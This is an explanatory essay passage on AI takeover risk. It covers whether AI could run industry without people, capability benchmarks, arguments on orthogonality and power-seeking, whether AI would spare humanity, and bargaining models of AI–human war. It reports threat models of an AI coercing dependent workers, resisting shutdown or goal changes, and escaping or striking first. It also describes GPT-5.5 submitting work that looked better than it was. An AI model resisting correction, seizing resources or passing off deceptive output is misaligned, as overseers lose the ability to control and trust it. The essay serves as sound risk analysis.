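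He worries more about repairs. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory, which makes it a bad investment for a business. A population of such robots could not sustain itself without people, because the robots would wear out faster than they could build replacements. Reliability is also hard to forecast. Ten years ago, the software of the self-driving taxi company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

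The number of robots also matters. Cotra guesses that AI today depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and that factories make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year from that level and no robot ever broke, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee similarly allows ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. They roughly agree on how long scaling up would take once it started but, as Cotra points out, they disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough for scaling up to have started.

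Robots would also need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that chipmakers cannot keep up with demand from AI companies, so it is profitable to train AI on those tasks before anyone vanishes. Cotra adds that AI may also become good enough at learning that it can start a job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but doubts that replacing their staff would speed up production much, since he assumes machines already do most of the routine work. Collier asked about less profitable industries further up the supply chain, such as mining. Cotra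 expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs together, much as language models learned coding and essay writing at about the same time.

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent system directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably work something out, but that it might take decades. He says aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. This part of the dispute depends on how quickly an AI much cleverer than any person could invent something radically new, and neither has much evidence about that.

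### Power over people it still needs

AI might become dangerous well before it is completely self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

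Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need to keep going. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could do the tasks that millions of robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. If machines did 99% of all work, the remaining 1% would still occupy over 30 million of the world's workers.

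The number of people AI systems still need matters because a large workforce is hard to control. It also matters how easily those people can be replaced. If Ana is the only person who can repair the power plant, she can ask for almost anything. If a thousand people can repair it, and the AI controls the food supply and the police, it can replace anyone who refuses. Cotra thinks it is plausible that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while it still relied on people for key physical tasks. Its dependence would give it a reason to keep enough of them alive, but no reason to keep them free or to look after the rest. In the debate she adds that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. She would like researchers to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and to track the figure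 over time.

A later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three stages of automation by what would happen to an industry's output if all its people left. Throughout history, output would have fallen to zero. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce something on their own, however little. In the formula of Growiec and colleagues, this is the point at which ω rises above zero. The industry reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess reached supremacy long ago, since a human partner now makes a chess computer play worse.

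Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives a more than 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but that most AI research is patient engineering, such as scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

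Cotra expects the resulting AI to learn physical skills from far less data than systems need today. Automating chipmaking, mining and power generation would then mainly require building enough robots. Lee expects that last step to take decades.

### How far AI has come

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* is one of the best measures of whether AI can do paid work. It is built from 240 real projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring platform Upwork, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

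The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the index's projects when it came out in 2025 and on 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, almost double the next-best score. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports this figure in *The Looming Labor Cliff* and warns that it does not mean AI could take over 41.3% of the world's jobs. The index leaves out physical work, projects that clients can judge only over a long period, and work that involves dealing directly with clients.

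Some failed work looks better than it is. In the July tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.25%.

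METR measures the length of task that an AI agent can finish about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Clark puts this length at 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would be able to finish tasks that take a person a full working year in about 20 months.

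Real work may not follow the same curve. Faisal also reports that no model met the standard on tasks that call for judgement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can finish in real research are much shorter than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. He suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so task length may be a poor guide to difficulty outside fields such as coding.

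Results on office work are also mixed. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives agents multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, and the best agents score about 75%. But Epoch AI found that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Consistency is also a problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's newest model was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial analysis. A human analyst can check its answers, but without people, only other AI systems could catch the mistakes.

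In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. In January, Cotra had said that AI could not yet run a profitable vending machine. Mollick's trial covered the launch of the business but not the year of sales.

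AI has also become better at controlling robots. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that robots controlled by its model solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that the model improved even at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Hinchcliffe reports that the model scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

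These results support Cotra's view that better brains can get more out of existing bodies. They do less to refute Lee, who had already said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary brains within ten years. He doubts the cost, number and durability of the bodies, which unscrewing a bottle cap once doesn't test.

AI can displace workers without layoffs, for example when a client stops hiring freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours.

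## Why would an AI want what people have, and would it leave them a share?

An AI that could run its own factories and power stations would still use land and energy, and how much it took would depend on its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are independent, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be too wise to want anything harmful, as some people hope. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A navigation app has a little of this skill, and it will find the fastest route whether the driver is going to a hospital or to rob a bank. At the other extreme, Bostrom imagines a machine cleverer than any person whose only goal is to count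 the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent being could still have a goal that seems pointless to us, such as counting sand. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom points out that this man may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner. He adds that even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without ever reaching that understanding.

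The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and gives little evidence about which ones developers will build. If developers succeed in giving a machine the goal they intended, that goal is the easiest way to predict its behaviour. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary of a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reconstructs the case for existential risk from two claims: that superintelligent AI is possible and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Together, these claims imply that such an AI might have a goal at odds with human survival, but showing that it probably would takes another argument.

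### Means that serve almost any end

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for the same means, is supposed to explain why an AI would want what people have. *Instrumental Convergence*, a companion page to a book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, compares this to drivers who have very different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return without any urge to, because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

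The sand counter cannot finish the count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. If someone changed its goal to growing roses, the sand would go uncounted, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. Better reasoning and technology would make the count more accurate. More energy and material would let it build more cameras, keep backup copies and defend the beach.

Bostrom allows exceptions to all of these. For example, if potential partners can inspect an agent's goals, it may win better deals by changing them so that it values keeping promises for its own sake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to protect their goals at all, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do something its goals require. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but a sand counter choosing today between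 two plans would still see that the plan in which it takes up roses leads to less counting.

The reason to acquire resources matters most to people, since they live on some of those resources. Even a machine with a small goal might keep acquiring them. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep going if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

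Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire resources without limit if it has no serious rivals and its technology makes expansion easy. An agent without that technology, or one surrounded by equals who had already claimed the resources, might not find expansion worthwhile. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that a superintelligent AI could find a use even for the atoms people are made of, and would see people as an obstacle because they want to keep their resources. Bostrom imagines a machine calculating the digits of pi that behaves well for years because cooperation produces the most digits, then turns on people as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying them.

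### Three times in four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this argument into a theorem about an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

Suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to a shutdown room that it can never leave. The right door opens onto a corridor that leads to a workshop, a garden and a library, and the robot will stay forever in whichever of the three it enters. It cares only about its average reward over the long run, so the time it spends in the corridor makes no difference.

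If the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to the four rooms at random, there are 24 equally likely orders. The left door is best only in the 6 orders where shutdown gets the 4. In the other 18, the best room is on the right. A robot with randomly drawn rewards therefore goes right three times in four, even though nobody designed it to prefer corridors or avoid shutdown.

The size of the rewards doesn't matter. If a set of rewards makes shutdown best, such as 4 for shutdown and 2 for the workshop, swapping those two numbers makes the right door best. Every set that favours shutdown can be paired this way with one that favours the right door, and some sets that favour the right door are left over, so shutdown can't be best in a majority of the possible orders. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, the robot would go right 99 times in 100. Turner and colleagues' theorem uses swaps like this in far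 more complicated environments. They give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it with the formula

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

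Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V* is the most reward it could collect from there on. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the shutdown room has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

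The result applies to agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve hidden information, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the analysis to imperfect decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience.

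A more serious limit is that the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. If training gave shutdown the highest reward in nine out of ten cases where an operator asked for it, the robot would usually go left, however many rooms there were on the right. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. A trained system also may not pursue the reward it received in training, like the agent that kept returning to the coin's old spot.

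Turner and colleagues proved that most rewards favour staying on and keeping options open. They conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

### Wanting power and taking it

Money would help most people with most of their plans, but few people rob banks. Thorstad, a philosopher, says he would not rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses this example to separate three easily confused claims: that power may be useful for a wide range of goals, that agents with those goals may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. The case for catastrophe needs the third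 claim, which is much stronger than the other two, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem establishes it.

One of his objections is to the counting of outcomes. Suppose an engineer replaces the shutdown room with a place called Dreamland, where the robot can move among nine states, each with its own random reward, but can only count sheep and can never leave. Nine of the twelve final outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the robot goes left, into Dreamland, three times in four. If the original count showed that most agents would resist shutdown, this one shows that most agents would choose to count sheep forever, which would make the safety problem very easy to solve.

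Nobody should believe that, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the prediction depends on which outcomes the agent regards as different, and the number of rooms alone can't settle it. A defender of the theorem can reply that most goals concern the outside world, where running a workshop changes a great deal and counting sheep changes nothing. That seems reasonable for the goals people would give an AI, but it assumes something about the AI's goals, and the argument was meant to work without such an assumption.

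Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent with learned values by counting swapped rewards. If we swapped the values of someone who would help an old woman cross the road, he would rob her instead. Adding more crimes to the list of things he could do increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, an AI that learns reasonably well from reasonable training doesn't end up with decent values just by luck.

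He accepts that training will produce some wrong goals. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly end civilisation. For a catastrophe, the AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model understands its instructions better than the machines in older thought experiments, which took instructions literally. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do with real power, since under Bostrom's thesis an agent can understand morality perfectly without acting on it.

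### An agent with random desires

The philosopher Gallow grants much more to Bostrom in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws them at random, and asks what she would probably do. He finds that for any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to acquire technology or save her own life.

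This is consistent with the result about the doors. The workshop, the garden and the library each beat shutdown half the time, but shutdown beats all three at once only one time in four. Gallow finds the same pattern in a game that offers Sia a prize each day and ends when she takes one. She will probably let the first prize go, because it is unlikely to be better than every prize that might follow.

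Gallow agrees that random desires favour options that lead to more choices later. He also finds that they tend to favour keeping one's desires unchanged and leaving less to chance, but he does not find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. Keeping options open can differ from staying alive. In his example, Sia, an agent with random desires, chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. She is much more likely to play, because the roulette allows many more possible plans.

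It is also unclear whether these tendencies would lead Sia to kill people. Killing them might leave her with fewer choices, since other people create many of the decisions anyone faces. Trying to kill them might also leave a great deal to chance, because nobody could be sure how they would respond. Gallow adds that something can be more likely than an alternative without being likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

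Gallow's model assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is unrelated to how much she likes a similar one. Ordinary goals don't work this way, since an agent that likes a world with a billion paperclips will presumably also like a world with a billion and one. The even odds he derives for any pair of options may therefore not hold for agents with recognisable goals. He similarly concludes that researchers must study what desires AI systems are likely to have in order to learn how dangerous they will be.

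Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that some steps promote almost any goal, so it has to explain what promoting a goal means, for example whether a step promotes a goal just by making success more likely.

### More power, or a different kind

The philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument against Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney describes an agent's power as the range of gambles it can choose between, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every gamble that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation also offers an improvement whatever the agent wants, as extra money or compute roughly does, the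 agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there.

But many situations give different kinds of power, and then nobody can say which is greater without knowing the agent's goals. The choice in Tarsney's proof is easy to work through with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 to the agent and a bad one 0.

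| The agent's goals | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is bad, the other three are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good, the other three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. We therefore can't predict both agents' choices by ranking the two options by power.

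This problem mostly disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it wants. Absolute power includes every other kind of power, so nearly any agent that maximises its expected success would want it, unless the attempt would seriously set back its goals or the agent already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict very little in a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope to control everything and trying would be dangerous. On this argument, an AI among equals is less worrying than one that could plausibly outmatch everybody, and greater capability would make power-seeking more likely, at least among agents with no goal that holds them back.

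Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether they will be averse to taking power or well enough aligned to use it kindly. He also points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

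### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Even if an AI wanted an enormous amount of energy, the solar system has plenty, and the Earth receives very little of it. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight that reaches it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

$$\frac{\pi\,(6.4\times10^{6})^{2}}{4\pi\,(1.5\times10^{11})^{2}}\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

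The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development therefore expect superintelligent machines to leave people alone.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't necessarily give $77 to anyone who asked. If he paid $77 for something, it would be because he wanted it. Yudkowsky also argues that people could not buy the sunlight, because an AI could use it to make whatever they offered in exchange, and more.

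He concludes that the size of the solar system is irrelevant to the argument. If an AI cared about people, it could keep them alive with a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of that sunlight. Growing their food would take about 0.05% of it, even if crops captured only 1% of the light that fell on them. Arnault's equivalent payment would be less than four cents.

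Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious AI systems because they make more money, in part by having the tenacity that hard problems require. Some systems might be content with a few gigawatts of power, but others could still want more, just as some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars while Elon Musk went on to become much richer. Yudkowsky argues that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one because that was the easiest way to get something done.

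He gives another reason to expect AIs to want a lot. If training produces an AI with a hundred different wants, more energy could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better. An AI with ninety-nine modest wants and one unlimited one would still build a Dyson sphere. If he is right, some AI would probably be ambitious if development continued without limits, though that AI might then have to deal with all the other AIs.

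### Would slight kindness be enough?

Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that the AI doesn't care about people at all. A comment on his essay urges him to address the view of the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that an AI might care about people slightly, and that this could be enough because sparing them would take so few of its resources.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might still spare them, because the solar system is so large that they need only a tiny share of its resources. Suppose an AI had built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the sun's light, and would give up a millionth of its energy to keep people on Earth alive. That would be a very cold attitude by human standards, but leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take less than 1/2,000 of that amount. If the AI would give up only one part in ten billion, it would not leave Earth all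 its sunlight, but it would still spare several hundred times the light needed to grow people's food. An AI with no concern for people would not spare them, however little it had to give up.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a state may seek power without wiping out every competitor, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states. They suggest that AI systems, too, might want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

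Christiano and Shulman's position therefore requires the AI to have a want that favours people, not just a lot of minor wants. Arnault's fortune would cover about two billion purchases at $77 each, but Yudkowsky points out that there are far more possible things to buy, so someone who bought at random would probably never buy the one that kept a particular stranger alive. There is reason to expect better odds for people, because developers train current systems on enormous amounts of human writing, most of which treats human life as important, and then train them to be helpful. Some form of concern for people may survive even when the training goes wrong in other ways.

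The AI would also have to care about people in the right way. An AI that wanted the human species to continue might keep a few thousand people in a reserve. One that valued human culture might be satisfied with preserving the libraries. One that wanted people to be happy might change them until they were. Each of these AIs would favour humanity in some sense, but none would leave most people with sunlight and let them go on with their lives.

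Noah Smith, an economics writer who thinks people may keep well-paid jobs, is not very afraid of superintelligent AI, but his reasons don't depend on its being kind. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, grants that it might kill everyone and says he knows of no law of the universe that rules this out. He finds the question close to unknowable, as if ants five million years ago had tried to guess what humans would do to their anthills. He adds that many other inventions could conceivably end humanity, including nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and perhaps video games so absorbing that people stop having children. He argues that a species that refused every such risk would still be hunting and gathering.

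Smith's argument is strong against anyone who thinks a conceivable catastrophe is reason enough to stop. But farming, unlike an AI agent, had no goals of its own, and Bostrom argues that we could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its final goals. If Tarsney is right, such predictions are most reliable for the agents Smith calls godlike. Gallow's results are more compatible with Smith's calm, because the tendencies he finds in agents with random desires don't clearly point towards extinction.

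The $77 figure assumes that the AI already controls the rest of the Sun's output. Sparing people would require a larger sacrifice at the start, when all its factories would be on Earth. Leaving people their farmland and power stations could slow its expansion by years, and they might switch it off or build a rival. An AI that cared slightly about people would have to accept those delays and dangers before sparing them became easy.

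## Would a clash of interests lead to an attack?

An AI that wants what people have may still do better by making a deal than by taking it. In the earlier example, a robot could seize Ana's acre instead of paying her $50 a day in rent, and it would make more that way if the seizure cost it less than $40 a day. If the seizure would cost $30 a day, Ana could lower the rent to $35. The robot would then make $80 − $35 + $10 = $55 a day by renting her land and trading with her, compared with $80 − $30 = $50 by seizing it, and Ana would get $35 a day instead of nothing.

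A war between countries destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree on a division close to the war's likely result. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used the bargaining model of war to analyse why countries sometimes fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to people and AI, and argues that what usually keeps enemies from fighting may be missing between them.

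### What a war is worth

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war. If they agree on a split that gives the AI between 40 and 60, neither would do better by fighting. In general, a split works if the AI's share, x, satisfies

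$$100p-c_A\;\le\;x\;\le\;100p+c_P$$

where p is the AI's chance of winning, c<sub>A</sub> is what a war would cost the AI, and c<sub>P</sub> is what it would cost people. Because war costs both sides something, the upper limit is always above the lower one, which leaves room for a deal.

The deal may be harsh for people. If the two sides are dividing 100 units, and the AI has a 95% chance of winning a war and would lose only 1 unit by fighting, it can expect 94 from a war and will accept nothing less. That leaves people with 6 at most. They would lose 10 by fighting, so they can expect 5 − 10 = −5 from a war and would do better to accept the deal. But if they needed 10 to survive, they would have no reason to accept 6, and might fight despite the poor odds.

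Goldstein gives three reasons why people and AI might fail to reach a deal or keep one. They may misjudge their strength, the balance of power may be shifting, or they may lack obvious limits that both would respect in a fight.

### Misjudged strength

Each side bases its demands on its own estimate of its chance of winning. If the winner would take everything at stake, worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, then two sides that each see a 70% chance of winning both expect 60 from a war. No split of 100 gives each of them 60. A deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to 120% or less. If the AI would lose only 1 by fighting, the limit falls to 111%, so smaller losses from war leave less room for error in the estimates.

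Countries can judge each other's strength by counting tanks and studying earlier wars. Nobody has fought a war against an AI, and Goldstein points out that its score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its chance of winning one. Germs and poison gas don't harm software, and the fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory. Researchers also have little insight into how a trained AI will pursue its goals, and its behaviour can change in unfamiliar settings.

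Two sides that are equally unsure who would win may still agree on the odds. Goldstein doubts that people and AI would agree, partly because they may analyse evidence in very different ways. He also expects people to be overconfident. A leader who thinks AI can never be more than an obedient tool will put the chance of human victory at 100%, demand at least 90 of the 100, and see no point in bargaining.

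Bluffing makes this worse, and some advantages are hard to prove without losing them. If an AI showed engineers the flaw that would let it shut down the power grid, they would fix the flaw. Goldstein suggests better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games that include AI, and AI designed to analyse evidence in ways closer to human reasoning.

### Shifting power

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose people and the AI divide 100 units every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. In a war, each side loses 10 units once. Each side has a 50% chance of winning this year, but from next year the AI would have a 95% chance and would lose only 1 unit by fighting.

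If people attack this year, they can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490. If they wait, the AI can give them at most all of this year's 100. From next year it can expect 0.95 × 900 − 1 = 854 from a war, so it will leave people at most 46 of the remaining 900. Waiting therefore gets people at most 146, so they do better to attack now.

The AI doesn't want this war either. It also expects 490 from fighting this year, and would promise people 50 a year, which would give each side 500 in total. But from next year it could expect 854 by breaking the promise and only 450 by keeping it, and no court could enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot make a believable promise to keep a deal later. People would not have this problem with an AI they knew to be friendly.

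In this example, people start the war, although the AI is the one becoming more dangerous. An AI that saw the attack coming might strike first. Goldstein cites Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger.

The incentive to attack depends on the size of the shift. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 57% and it still lost 10 by fighting, it could expect 503 from a war next year. People could then get up to 100 + 397 = 497 by waiting, slightly more than by attacking. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift. But Goldstein expects AI to gain power quickly and in jumps, partly because AI will increasingly help to improve AI.

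Some deals between people and the AI would change which side is stronger. If the AI agreed to let people install an off switch, it would be weaker in every later dispute. If people instead let the AI improve itself, they would be the weaker side. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel fought over in 1967, which would have given whoever held it an advantage in the next war. Compromise is also difficult because there is no obvious way to grant only part of an off switch.

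### Missing limits

Countries at war often hold back. They may confine the fighting to one region or avoid nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to hold back too. To reach this understanding without talking, they need what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to both sides. For example, if several people each write down a number above zero without talking, and they all win a prize if the numbers match, most choose 1. In war, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point.

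Goldstein argues that many of these limits rely on the two sides being alike. Armies spare each other's civilians partly to protect their own. An AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other people. With no obvious place to stop, a small clash could become a total war.

A lack of focal points mainly explains why a war might get worse, but it could also help start one, because a side that expects total war has more reason to strike first. Goldstein proposes remedies meant to make people and AI more alike. Governments could keep military AI clearly separate from civilian AI, or give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. They could also publish a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster treated as equal in value.

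The model also treats all AI systems as one side. Goldstein thinks they might organise themselves by pooling money, going on strike and setting up their own police, or fight as scattered guerrillas without a government. He borrows another example from Schelling, in which twenty people could together overpower a man with six bullets but will fail if they can't coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to act together.

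### Power far above the human level

Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. A much weaker system would pose little threat, and a much stronger one would have no need to bargain. People don't negotiate before they step on an anthill, because stepping on it costs them almost nothing. Some invented numbers show what happens in between, if 100 is at stake:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of a war to the AI | Least the AI would accept | Most people could keep |
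|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 95% | 1 | 94 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

The share that people can secure by threatening to fight falls with every row of the table, so one kind of risk does rise steadily with capability. The chance of a war may not, because it may be highest in the middle rows, where both sides could believe they would win, and lower at the bottom, where people know they would lose and might give in.

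The speed of change may also matter more than the level of power. An AI whose power stayed at 80% for decades could settle into stable terms with people, but if its power was about to jump from 5% to 80% in a year, people would have a strong reason to attack it while it was still weak. Even so, the strongest AI would not be safe, because a system that could take everything without losing anything would leave people something only if it cared about them or gained by keeping them.

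### The danger in owning AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law would push people and a misaligned AI into a war that both would rather avoid. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein start from the fact that an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shared 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, and the police and courts would help the company if the AI resisted. An AI that understood this would have a reason to escape or fight. A threat of punishment would not deter it, because it would already expect the company to delete it.

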